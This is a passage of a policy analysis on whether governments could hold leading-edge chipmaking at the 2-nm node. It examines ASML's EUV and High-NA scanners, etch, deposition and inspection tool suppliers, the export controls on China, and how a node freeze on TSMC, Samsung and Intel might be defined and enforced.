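In 2021 ASML expected to dominate EUV for at least four more years, and one member of the European Parliament thought rivals would probably catch up in 2025. None had by September 2026, when Reuters' *Analysis-ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA* said ASML had no commercial rival in EUV and a fair chance of staying dominant into the 2030s. The monopoly has outlasted the member's forecast, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to rely on it for a five-year cap.

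### How many machines ASML makes

ASML's *Financial performance* reports sales of 48 EUV scanners in 2025 (44 standard and four High-NA), up from 42 standard and two High-NA in 2024. These are small numbers for machines on which all leading-edge chipmaking depends, but they are growing quickly. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard scanners at around 65 in 2026. It planned to add 30 percent in 2027, for a total of about 85, and was looking into a further 30 percent for 2028, which would bring the total to about 110.

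The plans could slip. Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand* reports that in 2022 ASML was aiming for an annual capacity of 90 EUV scanners by 2025 or 2026. ASML fell short of that target partly because demand weakened, and even its 2027 plan is below it.

Reuters puts the price at about $200 million for a standard scanner and $400 million for a High-NA one. The standard-scanner figure looks low for current sales. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML took $4.59 billion for 17 EUV scanners (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026), an average of $270 million each. Even if one of those was a High-NA machine at $400 million, the other 16 would have averaged about $260 million.

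Chipmakers want more scanners than ASML can supply. Standard scanners are nearly sold out through 2027, and ASML expects demand to exceed its planned output in 2028. Some customers have asked about ordering for 2030. LaPedus, in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, cites a TD Cowen analyst who thinks TSMC might get 38 of the 88 machines he expects in 2027, though it would like about 45. That is one analyst's guess, but it fits what ASML's managers say about their customers.

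### Which nodes need High-NA scanners

TSMC has said repeatedly that its next nodes don't require the newer High-NA machine. If they did, governments could hold the industry in place by controlling a few deliveries a year. In April 2025 Kevin Zhang, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, said that from N2 to A14 the company could do without High-NA and still "maintain similar complexity in terms of processing steps" (van Gerven, 2025, *TSMC skips high-NA for A14*). A few weeks later he said that TSMC will adopt the machine when it offers a "meaningful, measurable benefit" (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reiterates it doesn't need High-NA EUV for 1.4nm-class process technology*). He declined to say how far A14 relies on multiple patterning.

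In April 2026 TSMC added two nodes for 2029 (TSMC, 2026). A13 is a shrink of A14 that takes up 6 percent less area, and A12 is a version of A14 with the power supply on the back of the wafer. *Why is TSMC not in a rush to adopt high-NA EUV?* (van Gerven, 2026) reports TSMC's confirmation that it will make both on standard EUV scanners. A year earlier there had been rumours that a version of A14 with backside power would be TSMC's first High-NA node, but A12, which fits that description, won't use High-NA.

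TSMC did not set a date for using High-NA in high-volume manufacturing until September 2026, when it and ASML jointly announced that it intends to start in 2030, on a number of layers that will rise with each node (ASML, 2026). TSMC already has some of the machines. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked in June that it would be "a bit embarrassing" to say how many, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

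Intel is further along with High-NA but has kept the option of using standard scanners. It first planned to use High-NA for its 18A process, then postponed it to the next one, 14A. At a conference in 2025 it described two ways of making 14A's tightest layers, one with a single High-NA exposure and the other with three exposures on a standard scanner and about 40 process steps in all. Tom's Hardware's *Intel hedges its bet for High-NA EUV with the 14A process node* (2025) reports Intel's claim that the two give equal yields and follow the same design rules, so a customer wouldn't have to change its chip design. Intel prefers High-NA because it is cheaper.

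Some production evidence now supports the claim. Since July 2026 Intel has been shipping laptop processors with a few 18A layers printed on High-NA machines. Tom's Hardware's *Intel becomes the first company to ship high-volume logic chips* explains that the fab can run those layers on either type of scanner and use the wafers interchangeably. Intel says it has put more than a million wafers through High-NA machines, counting tests and research. But 18A is the easier case because it was designed for standard scanners. Nobody outside Intel can yet check whether three exposures match one at 14A's spacings.

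| Process | Maker | Planned start | Use of High-NA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18A | Intel | In production | Optional on a few layers |
| A16 and A14 | TSMC | A14 in 2028 | None |
| 14A | Intel | 2028 | Planned for the tightest layers, with a standard-EUV alternative |
| New memory chips | Samsung and SK Hynix | 2028 | Planned |
| A13 and A12 | TSMC | 2029 | None |
| Later nodes | TSMC | From 2030 | Planned, on a growing number of layers |

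If the manufacturers are right about their own processes, no logic node with a published date before 2030 needs a High-NA scanner. They have some reason to understate their need, since seeming indifferent helps a buyer negotiate over a $400 million machine. But TSMC has told customers to design products for A14 in 2028, so bluffing about what that node requires would be expensive.

The 2030 date is also when TSMC would adopt High-NA scanners, which may be well before it needs them. TSMC chooses machines by cost, and it may be able to make its 2030 node on older scanners with more exposures. ASML seems to expect standard scanners to stay useful. Its roadmap, as Tom's Hardware describes it, includes a standard model for 2032–33 intended for the A10 and A7 generations, though chipmakers would presumably use it alongside High-NA machines.

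Makers of large AI chips have another reason to delay adopting High-NA scanners. A High-NA scanner exposes half the area that a standard EUV scanner does, so a chip larger than that area needs two precisely joined exposures, which engineers call stitching. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* describes this as the main doubt about demand for the machines. ASML and TSMC want to solve the problem by replacing today's 6-inch masks with 12-inch ones, and aim to have a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033. Intel offers stitching now, and designers can also arrange a chip so that no critical circuit crosses the join. Even so, High-NA will probably remain awkward to use for the biggest AI processors for several more years.

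### Three orders a government could give

The mildest order would ban sales of High-NA scanners. By itself, it can't hold the industry at N2. TSMC would go ahead with A14, A13 and A12 unchanged. Intel would pay more for 14A, but would still have the High-NA machines in its Oregon fab. The ban would affect memory makers first. Samsung and SK Hynix both plan to use High-NA from 2028, and AI processors need a lot of memory, but these firms also own standard scanners and know how to pattern a layer more than once. The order would start to raise the cost of new logic nodes around 2030.

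Even a ban on all EUV sales would leave TSMC with scanners that can print every node it has announced through 2029. ASML's roadmap lists a scanner due in 2030–31 as its model for A14, but TSMC plans to start A14 two years earlier, so it must intend to begin on models that exist now or will arrive in 2027.

The ban would quickly cut the number of wafers chipmakers could process. If it began in January 2027, they would have missed about 195 standard scanners (85 + 110) by the end of 2028. If they owned between 300 and 400 at the start, which is roughly the sum of ASML's yearly sales, they would finish 2028 with 33 to 39 percent fewer scanners than without the ban. The percentage loss of exposures would be somewhat greater because the missing machines are faster than those already installed. The model due in 2027 will handle 260 wafers an hour.

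A fixed number of scanners might even encourage chipmakers to move to new nodes. The scarce resource would be scanner time, and the amount of circuitry a scanner helps to make in a year depends on two things:

$$\text{circuitry per scanner} \propto \frac{\text{density}}{\text{EUV exposures per wafer}}$$

An EUV scanner running nonstop at 230 wafers an hour makes about two million exposures a year. If an N2 wafer needs 20 exposures (an invented figure), that is enough for 100,000 wafers. If an A14 wafer needed 24, the same scanner could serve only 84,000, but A14 fits about 20 percent more circuitry on each wafer, so the total circuitry would be the same. With fewer than 24 exposures per wafer, TSMC would get more circuitry from its scanners by switching to A14, and its customers would also get the power savings. Zhang's remark about similar complexity suggests that the increase in exposures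 is small.

The present shortage is a weak test of this. ASML can't meet demand, so its customers are ordering years ahead and buying upgrades for the machines they have. TSMC hasn't postponed A14 to save scanner time, and it announced A13 and A12 during the shortage. But a total ban would be far more severe than getting 38 machines instead of 45. TSMC usually equips new fabs for a new node and keeps the old ones busy. Under a ban it would have to take scanners from N5 or N3 lines, whose customers would object, so A14 might spread slowly. AI companies would notice, since most AI chips are made on nodes that are several years old.

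Any such ban would also have to cover upgrades. ASML shipped early NXE:3800E machines at 195 wafers an hour and can raise them to 230, which increases a scanner's output by 18 percent. It did so many of these upgrades in 2025 that a substantial part of its EUV revenue moved from its sales figures to its service figures. If a ban stopped deliveries but allowed upgrades, chipmakers could keep increasing production for a year or two.

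Over a longer period the ban would probably limit nodes as well. Multiple patterning works only if each exposure aligns very precisely with the one before, and each new scanner model improves this alignment a little. By the early 2030s chipmakers would have to print much finer layers with ageing machines, without High-NA, and with more exposures per wafer. At some point the extra exposures would cancel the gain in density. Based on the companies' published plans, that would happen no earlier than 2030, so a five-year cap that began in 2027 and relied only on banning sales would do little to limit nodes for at least its first three years.

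The third order, to stop servicing the machines already in fabs, is the only one that affects the scanners that will print A14. Even immersion scanners, which are simpler, need specialist maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute. EUV scanners also have a collector that slowly gets coated with tin and a droplet generator that wears out. Without ASML's engineers, output would fall at every node that uses EUV, including those the cap was supposed to permit. Phone makers and data centres would run short of chips, as would any AI developer the governments meant to restrict. How fast output would fall is uncertain, and TSMC has more skilled staff and more spare machines to strip for parts than any other customer.

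A more targeted version would make service conditional: ASML would keep maintaining the scanners of any fab that stayed at N2 and withdraw its engineers from any fab that started producing A14. This comes closer to a real node cap than either ban on sales, because the installed machines, otherwise a weakness of the policy, become its means of enforcement, and a compliant fab would lose nothing it already has. Somebody would have to establish which node each fab is running. Casteels reports ASML's claim that it can account for every installed EUV machine through remote telemetry, but a scanner's location doesn't reveal the node. Governments would still need inspectors inside the fab or a right to the production data that TSMC guards most closely.

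## Etch, deposition and inspection tools

TSMC can reach A14 without a new kind of scanner, but at N2 it had to change the transistor, which depended mostly on machines other than scanners. Through the 3-nanometre generation, TSMC and Intel made the channel, the strip of silicon that carries the current, as an upright fin with the gate wrapped over three sides. At 2 nanometres, both firms use gate-all-around transistors, in which the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets. The gate surrounds each sheet, so it can shut off the current more fully.

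A scanner projects its pattern from above, so it can set the width of a sheet but not its thickness or the gap underneath. Those dimensions are a few nanometres, smaller than anything an EUV scanner can print, and depend on how precisely the fab can add and remove material.

### Making one gate-all-around transistor

A deposition tool first grows alternating crystal layers of silicon and silicon-germanium. *3D Atomic-Scale Metrology of Strain Relaxation and Roughness in Gate-All-Around (GAA) Transistors* (2025) gives the sequence for test devices with three sheets. The silicon layers will become the channels, and the silicon-germanium holds them apart until the fab removes it. The scanner prints narrow strips, an etch tool cuts through the stack to leave them standing, and the fab lays a dummy gate across each strip to keep a place for the real one.

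An etch tool then cuts a short distance sideways into the exposed ends of the silicon-germanium, and a deposition tool fills the notches with insulator. These inner spacers separate the gate from the source and drain, the transistor's two end terminals. *Development of SiGe Indentation Process Control for Gate-All-Around FET Technology Enablement* (2022) explains that cutting too deep harms the gate length and the transistor's performance. If the cut is too shallow, the spacer may be too thin to protect the source and drain during a later etch. The notches are underneath the sheets, out of view of a top-down microscope, so engineers infer their depth from how the structure scatters light.

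After growing the source and drain, the fab removes the dummy gate and the remaining silicon-germanium, which leaves the silicon sheets suspended. A normal plasma etch drives ions straight down, so it can't clear material from under a sheet. Hitachi Hyoron's *Semiconductor Device Manufacturing & Inspection Equipment* describes a tool that blocks the ions with a plate and lets through only reactive gas particles, which can etch sideways. Semiconductor Engineering's *Highly Selective Etch Rolls Out For Next-Gen Chips* explains that, with the right chemistry, such particles etch one material and leave another intact.

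The etch must remove the silicon-germanium while taking off very little silicon. Suppose a silicon sheet is 30 nm wide and 5 nm thick, so the etch has to travel 15 nm inwards from each edge. If it removes silicon-germanium ten times as fast as silicon, the edges of the sheet lose about 1.5 nm from both the top and the bottom, which is over half their thickness. If it removes silicon-germanium a hundred times as fast, they lose 0.3 nm in total.

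The fab then builds the real gate in the gaps. It oxidises the silicon surface and coats it with hafnium oxide and metal by atomic layer deposition. The tool lets in a gas that sticks to every exposed surface in a single layer, pumps out the excess, and lets in a second gas that reacts with the first. Each cycle adds roughly a tenth of a nanometre on every side of every sheet, so engineers control the thickness by counting cycles. More etching follows, and Izawa, Morimoto and Shinoda (2025) discuss how to pattern the gate metals and cut back the finished gate stack without eroding the material that should stay.

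The 2-nm generation also brought new materials for the wiring and contacts. The Dutch toolmaker ASM International reports that molybdenum deposition and a method that grows film only on chosen surfaces have entered volume production for this node (ASM, 2026). The American toolmaker Applied Materials claims that its molybdenum system cuts contact resistance by up to 15 percent compared with tungsten, according to Digital Today.

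Intel's 18A and TSMC's A16 add power wiring on the back of the wafer. To make it, the fab bonds the finished face to a second wafer, removes nearly all the original silicon from behind, etches tiny holes through to the transistors and fills them with metal. Scanners have to align the back with the front, but most of the extra work is bonding, thinning, etching and deposition.

### Who makes the tools

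Five companies sell 80 to 85 percent of all chipmaking equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP. They are ASML, Japan's Tokyo Electron, and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. ASM International is smaller but leads in atomic layer deposition.

| Tool | Leading supplier | Its share | Alternatives |
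|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and measurement | KLA (US) | 60–74% | Applied Materials (about 10%) |
| Coating and developing resist | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 91% | Few |
| Atomic layer deposition | ASM International (Netherlands) | Over 55% | Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam, Kokusai (Japan) |
| Dry etch | Lam (US) | Not published by Lam | Tokyo Electron (23%), Applied Materials, Hitachi, Chinese firms |

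The range for KLA comes from two investors' estimates. 24/7 Wall St.'s *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs* (2026) puts its 2025 share at 73.8 percent, while Henry Fund (2026) puts it at about 60 percent. The Tokyo Electron figures, also for 2025, are from Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026), which the company commissioned. Quartr's *ASM International (ASM) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) gives the deposition share, and SemiAnalysis' *Going Vertical Gate All Around 3D* names the rivals, including Kokusai, whose share of machines that coat many wafers at once is about 70 percent. Shares also change from year to year. Castellano (2026), in *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025*, finds that Lam and KLA gained share in the markets they serve while Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron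 lost share.

Narrower steps sometimes have only one supplier. Envalith puts Tokyo Electron's share of sideways etching for gate-all-around transistors at 100 percent. But Hitachi offers a tool for the same kind of work, so a chipmaker cut off from Tokyo Electron could switch, probably after months of testing. Lam once had the whole market for etching the deep channels in flash memory, until Tokyo Electron developed a rival machine that it said was 2.5 times faster, according to Yole Group's *Tokyo Electron takes aim at NAND etching leader Lam Research*. The most likely challenger to a monopoly in etch is a company that already makes etchers, whereas no company besides ASML makes EUV lithography machines.

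Controlling etch and deposition tools would also require more governments to agree than controlling EUV scanners. Germany, the Netherlands or the United States could halt new EUV scanners on its own. Makers of etch and deposition tools mostly compete with each other, so their governments would have to act together. If Washington stopped Applied Materials and Lam from equipping an A14 fab, Tokyo Electron and ASM International could take many of the orders. Tokyo Electron has cut its lead times to three or four months, far less than the wait for an EUV scanner.

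The main exception is inspection, where two American companies, KLA and Applied Materials, together have about 84 percent of the market by the higher estimate. Japanese companies similarly dominate the market for machines that coat and develop resist.

### What the controls on China have tested

In October 2022 the United States restricted tools and services for Chinese fabs that make logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, or comparably advanced memory. The rule also bars American citizens, residents and companies from supporting such fabs without a licence, which includes servicing equipment the fabs already own.

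Japan followed in July 2023 with licence requirements for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, most of them for deposition, etch, cleaning or lithography. In 2024 the United States added controls on the know-how for producing gate-all-around chips. The US list also covers etchers that remove silicon-germanium sideways at least 100 times as fast as they remove silicon, the ratio in the example above. This is a more meaningful limit than "2 nm", but a toolmaker could still design a machine that falls just below it. The House committee warns that companies can try to design around such technical parameters.

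Chinese customers kept buying. By the committee's count, they spent $38 billion with the five large toolmakers in fiscal 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022 and 39 percent of the companies' revenue. The total includes scanners and servicing. ASML's part was probably $9 billion to $12 billion, which leaves at least $26 billion for the other four. Tokyo Electron still made 34.1 percent of its sales, or about ¥833 billion, in China in the year to March 2026.

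Much of this trade was legal because the strictest rules apply to named companies. Countrywide controls cover a few dozen types of tool that only advanced fabs need, but many machines work equally well on old and new nodes. A Chinese fab that isn't on a list can buy these machines, and the committee worries that it may pass them on or use them for more advanced chips than it declared. Lam's sales show how quickly customers can change. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to Chinese companies already under restrictions fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that Washington had restricted by February 2025 rose by about $2 billion.

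The gap between American and allied controls was just as important. From 2022 to 2024, the three American toolmakers cut their sales to companies already under US restrictions by 56 percent, to $786 million. Over the same period, those companies' share of worldwide revenue more than tripled at both Tokyo Electron and ASML, which sold them $1.23 billion and $2.98 billion of equipment respectively in 2024. The American foreign direct product rule exempts Japan and the Netherlands, an exemption that a 2026 bill, the MATCH Act, is meant to close. ASML's sales are little evidence that buyers replaced American tools, since its scanners don't compete with them, but Tokyo Electron competes directly with the American firms.

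Even so, the controls had some effect. The committee finds that China's capacity for advanced logic grew little after 2020 and remains a small part of the world total. The controls also cost the toolmakers little. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, told investors that if customers didn't invest in China, they would invest somewhere else. Tokyo Electron expected demand for advanced-chip equipment to offset its shrinking Chinese orders, according to TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025). The toolmakers would have far more reason to fight a node cap, because it would reduce that advanced business and leave no other country for the investment to move to.

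### How far Chinese makers have replaced foreign tools

In 2023, Chinese toolmakers supplied 3.2 percent of the world market and 14 percent of their home market, up from 6 percent in 2020. They have grown quickly since. Naura, the largest, makes etch and deposition tools and increased its revenue by 30 percent in the first half of 2025. AMEC, a smaller maker of etchers, grew by 44 percent, according to The Decoder's *China's semiconductor independence push is turning US export controls into a domestic boom*.

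State-owned China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) ranks Naura fifth and AMEC thirteenth among the world's toolmakers in 2025. Naura's rank looks too high. The article puts its revenue at up to about $7.5 billion, but leaves KLA, which took in $12.2 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, out of the top five. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* includes KLA in its top five, which has no newcomers since 2024.

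Progress varies by step:

- In cleaning and resist removal, analysts whom The Decoder cites put China at about 50 percent self-sufficiency. These are among the easier tools to replace.
- In etch, Naura has put tools into use at 14 nm and is testing others on a 7-nm line at SMIC, according to Reuters reporting carried by GDN Online. Naura and AMEC are partly replacing Lam and Tokyo Electron there. Naura also supplies etchers for memory chips with more than 300 layers.
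- In inspection, KLA has "no credible at scale competitor" anywhere, in Henry Fund's judgement.

The 7-nm result is several generations short of what a 2-nm fab needs. SMIC's 7-nm chips use fins, so the test doesn't show whether Naura's tools can remove silicon-germanium from under a nanosheet. A trial on one production line also gives little evidence of whether a machine can run for months at a good yield.

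Beijing is giving Chinese toolmakers a guaranteed market. Chinese chipmakers must use at least 50 percent domestic equipment when they add capacity, according to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). China has not published the rule, and the report relies on three unnamed people, who said the rule took effect earlier in 2025 (SiliconANGLE's *China targets semiconductor self-sufficiency with ‘50% rule’ imposed on local chipmakers*, 2025). Officials allow more leeway on advanced lines, where local tools are scarcer (Infrastructure Brief's *China sets 50% local chip equipment mandate*). A fab could therefore meet the quota mostly with simpler machines, so the 50 percent figure doesn't mean that China can do half the steps of a 2-nm process.

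The export controls helped create this market. Before them, Chinese fabs preferred foreign equipment and gave local suppliers few chances to improve. Now a fab can put one Chinese etcher into a line of proven foreign machines, see what goes wrong and send the results to the maker. The House committee wants to prevent this by restricting nearly all tools at once, so that Chinese firms would have to replace them all together. A new scanner is harder to introduce piece by piece, because it prints nothing useful until every part works.

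### Whether withholding these tools would stop the next node

A ban on new etch and deposition tools would probably do less to stop A14 than a ban on scanners. More governments would have to take part, and the remaining suppliers could expand faster. The most defensible technical threshold for the ban would be the change from fin to gate-all-around transistors, which TSMC, Samsung and Intel have already made. A14 uses a later version of the same kind of transistor as N2, so TSMC already owns machines for most of the necessary steps. It would want better ones, and ASM International expects to win more business at 1.4 nm, but a supplier's sales forecast doesn't show that the node is impossible without them.

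Cutting off parts and service would hurt more. Tokyo Electron earns about a quarter of its revenue from its Field Solutions business, which sells parts and upgrades for existing machines. But as with EUV, a general cutoff would also reduce output at the nodes a cap was meant to allow.

Restricting inspection tools is more promising. A fab that has made N2 chips for years knows where its defects usually occur and can check a sample of wafers. Engineers developing a new node have to find defects they haven't seen before, some hidden under sheets a few nanometres thick. Withholding KLA's newest machines should therefore slow a new node more than an old one, and the United States could impose most of this restriction alone. But TSMC would keep the inspection tools it has, and nobody has tried such a restriction on a leading chipmaker. It might delay A14 by lowering the node's early yields, without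 preventing it.

Etch and deposition tools could become a more effective means of control in the 2030s, when chipmakers hope to stack one transistor on top of another. That design will need more of the sideways etching and layer-by-layer coating that N2 introduced. According to Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Interview Report*, Tokyo Electron is already developing tools for it. But by then Naura and AMEC will have had several more years of guaranteed customers. A long cap that depended on these tools would work only if Chinese firms stayed behind in the part of chipmaking equipment where they are catching up fastest.

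## The leading-edge fabs: TSMC, Samsung and Intel

TSMC, Samsung and Intel already own the machines that make 2-nanometre chips. A ban on new tools would slow them only gradually, so governments that wanted to stop the next node soon would have to restrict the fabs directly. The restrictions would apply to only a few companies, but would have to state in measurable terms what those companies may not do.

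### Who makes which node in late 2026

TSMC started volume production of its 2 nm node, N2, at Kaohsiung in southern Taiwan (Jacobs, *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production*), and now also makes N2 chips at Hsinchu. In the third quarter of 2026, N2 brought in 8 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue, compared with 33 percent for 3 nm and 28 percent for 5 nm (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*, 2026).

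Wafer volumes are harder to establish, because the companies don't publish them by node. PurePC's *TSMC osiągnie miesięcznie 140 000 wafli w litografii 2 nm* cites a Taiwanese newspaper's forecast that TSMC will make 140,000 N2 wafers a month by the end of 2026. TSMC probably sold far fewer per month in the third quarter. N2's 8% share of its $46.7 billion revenue was about $3.7 billion. At $30,000 a wafer, a price common in press reports, that is about 125,000 wafers in three months, or 42,000 a month. Wafers take months to finish, so TSMC may be starting many more than it sells, but 140,000 is at best its monthly capacity at the end of the year.

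| Company | Most advanced node in production | Where | Announced next steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | N2 | Taiwan | A16 in 2027, A14 in 2028, A13 and A12 in 2029 |
| Samsung | SF2 (first-generation 2 nm) | South Korea | 2 nm in Texas in 2027, third-generation 2 nm in 2028, 1.4 nm in 2029 |
| Intel | 18A | United States | 14A in 2028 |
| Rapidus | None yet | Japan | 2 nm in 2027 |

These dates change. TSMC was aiming to start A16 in the second half of 2026, but the roadmap in DonanımHaber's *TSMC, 2029'a kadarki yol haritasını açıkladı* lists it for 2027. Samsung's first plant at Taylor, Texas, is about two years late. 世界新聞網's *三星德州晶片廠據傳最快12月試產 二號廠也將動工* reports that trial production there may begin in mid to late December 2026, with Tesla's AI6 chip to follow in the second half of 2027. Rapidus's date is the least certain in the table because it is a young company that has never run a commercial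 fab and depends heavily on Japanese government money and IBM technology.

Samsung is a distant second among contract chipmakers. 조's *퀄컴 놓쳤는데 테일러는 찼다…삼성 2나노, AI칩이 채운다* puts TSMC's share of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 72.5 percent and Samsung's at 5.9 percent. It also cites a trade-press report that the yield of SF2, Samsung's 2-nm process, is approaching 60 percent. PurePC estimates Samsung's 2-nm output at the end of 2026 at 21,000 wafers a month, 15 percent of its figure for TSMC.

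TSMC's A14 node is already well advanced. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that a test chip had reached close to 90 percent of the target device performance, with a yield close to 90 percent on its memory block. He added that developing such a node and bringing it to high volume now takes five to seven years. TSMC must therefore already be working on the nodes it hopes to sell in the early 2030s, and could finish them during a freeze that allowed research.

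### What an order to freeze would have to forbid

A ban on "new nodes" would miss much of the progress, because chipmakers keep improving a node after its launch. TSMC introduced N5 in 2020. TSMC says N4P, a later version of the same technology, runs 11 percent faster than N5 and fits 6 percent more transistors into the same area. Similarly, N3P is about 5 percent faster and 4 percent denser than N3E.

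TSMC promises that A14 will be 10 to 15 percent faster than N2, but the N2 family could come close to that speed. N2P is 5 percent faster than N2, and N2U should add another 3 to 4 percent, or about 9 percent in total. If the order also allowed A16, whose backside power supply makes it 8 to 10 percent faster than N2P, the total would be 13 to 16 percent ($1.05 \times 1.08$ to $1.05 \times 1.10$). A freeze that allowed A16 would therefore block A14's gain in density but hardly any of its gain in speed.

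Yield is harder to regulate because engineers raise it by adjusting exposures, etches and materials, the same methods they use to develop a better process. If Samsung raised the yield of SF2 from 60 to 90 percent, it would get 50 percent more working chips from each wafer without changing the size of its transistors. If the order forbade every adjustment, Samsung would have to keep discarding 40 percent of its SF2 chips. If it allowed adjustments "for yield", an inspector would have to judge the purpose of each one.

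The order would also need to define production. TSMC plans to start "risk production" of A14 in 2027, a year before volume production. In risk production, a chipmaker runs customers' designs before it has fully qualified the process. A ban on volume production alone would let TSMC complete that stage and perhaps sell the output. A limit on wafers per month for any unapproved process would close this gap, but inspectors would have to count wafers.

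### Testing the definitions on borderline processes

US export rules define an advanced logic chip as one with a non-planar transistor or a node of "16/14 nanometers or less". A planar transistor lies flat in the silicon, while a non-planar one has fins or stacked sheets. TSMC's 16-nm process added fins to its planar 20-nm process but kept essentially the same wiring. The rule sensibly covers only the 16-nm process, since the fins were the real advance. It also covers Intel's 22-nm process of 2011, which had fins despite its larger node number. The transistor test makes the rule much harder to evade by relabelling. But TSMC's N2 and A14 are far beyond the rule's threshold, so the definition is useless for a cap unless it adds a test based on a newer type of transistor.

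Gate-all-around transistors would be a poor criterion for a cap. Samsung has used them since 2022 in its 3-nm process, while TSMC kept using fin transistors throughout its own 3-nm generation. A ban on gate-all-around would have stopped Samsung's process and allowed TSMC's, which analysts generally rate as denser. It also couldn't separate TSMC's N2 from its A14, since both use gate-all-around transistors.

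The treaty from Scher and colleagues uses its 28-nm line to find out where chips are, so drawing the line generously helps. A production limit at 28 nm would make no sense, because fabs at that node make ordinary parts for cars and cameras. The treaty's limit on unmonitored computing doesn't depend on the node. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility, and a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two, so a better process doesn't loosen the limit.

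A cap on production could use density instead, but TSMC gives several figures for it. The company told investors that A14 has close to 20 percent more chip density than N2. Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* describes TSMC's presentations to chip designers, in which A14's gain over N2P is 22, 23 or 25 percent, depending on the measure. These figures could all be correct, but a treaty that set a limit at "20 percent above N2" without specifying a test circuit would lead to disputes.

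On-chip memory makes a better test circuit, because it repeats one small cell millions of times and an inspector could measure that cell under an electron microscope. Hardwareluxx reports about 48 megabits per square millimetre for A14, 28 percent more than N2, which puts N2 at about 37.5. A limit of 42 would stop A14 but allow N2 and probably A16, whose gain in overall density is at most 10 percent. The same test would have worked badly a few years ago, because memory density rose by only 6 percent between N5 and N3E, while logic density rose by 60 percent. TSMC plans to offer memory stacked on A14 chips starting in 2029, so the limit would have to count each layer separately. A workable order would probably limit both memory density and logic density, and ban backside power by name if it were meant to stop A16.

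### Two companies that stopped

Intel was stuck on its 14-nm node for about five years. It introduced the node in 2014 and planned to follow it with 10 nm in about 2016. Intel set a very ambitious target for 10 nm, 2.7 times the density of 14 nm, and tried to reach it with multiple patterning instead of EUV. Yields were poor, and Intel repeatedly postponed volume production, until 2019. TSMC had started volume production on its comparable 7-nm process in 2018. AMD, Intel's main rival in processors, used that process and took market share from Intel. TSMC moved on to 5 nm in 2020.

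The delay also shows how much a company can improve its chips without moving to a new node. In 2017 Intel claimed that its second revision of 14 nm was 26 percent faster than the original at the same power. Its top mainstream desktop processor, made at 14 nm throughout, went from four cores and a peak speed of 4.2 gigahertz in 2015 to ten cores and 5.3 gigahertz in 2020. The 2020 chip was larger and used much more electricity, so the node did limit Intel, but customers still got a considerably better processor.

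GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker that had taken over AMD's fabs, voluntarily suspended its 7-nm programme indefinitely in August 2018, although it had already bought EUV scanners for its fab in New York State. It judged that too few customers would buy the chips to repay the investment. AMD announced the same day that it would concentrate its 7-nm products at TSMC, and IBM later chose Samsung. GlobalFoundries kept selling chips at 12 nm and above and listed on the stock market in 2021. A chipmaker can evidently stay in business without moving to the next node, at least when demand for older ones is strong.

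In both cases the frontier kept moving because TSMC had a working process and room to grow. A freeze that left out TSMC would achieve very little. One that bound TSMC and Intel but left out Samsung would be undermined more slowly and less certainly. Samsung plans its 1.4-nm node for 2029, a year after A14, and customers would have to redesign their chips to use it. On PurePC's figures, Samsung would need almost three years to reach TSMC's present scale even if it doubled its leading-edge output every year ($140/21 \approx 6.7$, or 2.7 doublings). TSMC's frustrated customers would pay for much of that expansion, and ASML could sell Samsung the scanners that TSMC no longer needed.

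A freeze that left out Samsung would thus delay the next node by perhaps a year and its large-volume production by several. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that an American pause in AI development might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an American-Chinese pause without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. Fabs take longer to build than AI models do to train, so leaving out one participant does less damage to a chipmaking freeze than to an AI pause, as long as that participant isn't the leader.

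The list of companies could also grow. 张's *台积电法说会*, which includes a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October 2026 investor call, records that TSMC is discussing using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant. Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any such fab. An order addressed to three named companies might miss a plant that one firm owns and another operates, so it should apply to whoever runs the process.

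### Taiwan already limits nodes by location

Taiwan's government already limits which nodes TSMC may use abroad. The company needs government approval for large foreign investments, and under a policy known as N-1, its overseas fabs must stay at least one generation behind its most advanced fabs in Taiwan. Since late 2025, officials have described a stricter version, N-2, which requires a gap of two generations.

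TSMC's schedule fits the policy so far. It began making 3-nm chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022 and expects to start in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张, and in Japan in 2028. By then it will have been making N2 in Taiwan for about two years. But the overseas fabs would lag anyway for commercial reasons, because TSMC develops its processes near Hsinchu and finds it easier to start production close to its engineers. The schedule can't show how much the rule restrains the company.

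When TSMC could make N2 in Arizona under the N-2 rule depends on whether A16 counts as a generation. If it does, N2 will be two generations behind once A14 enters production in 2028. If A16 is only a version of N2, TSMC would have to wait for the node after A14, probably until 2030 or later. Officials will have to settle the question, because TSMC has told its American customers that it will build several more Arizona fabs for 2 nm and below.

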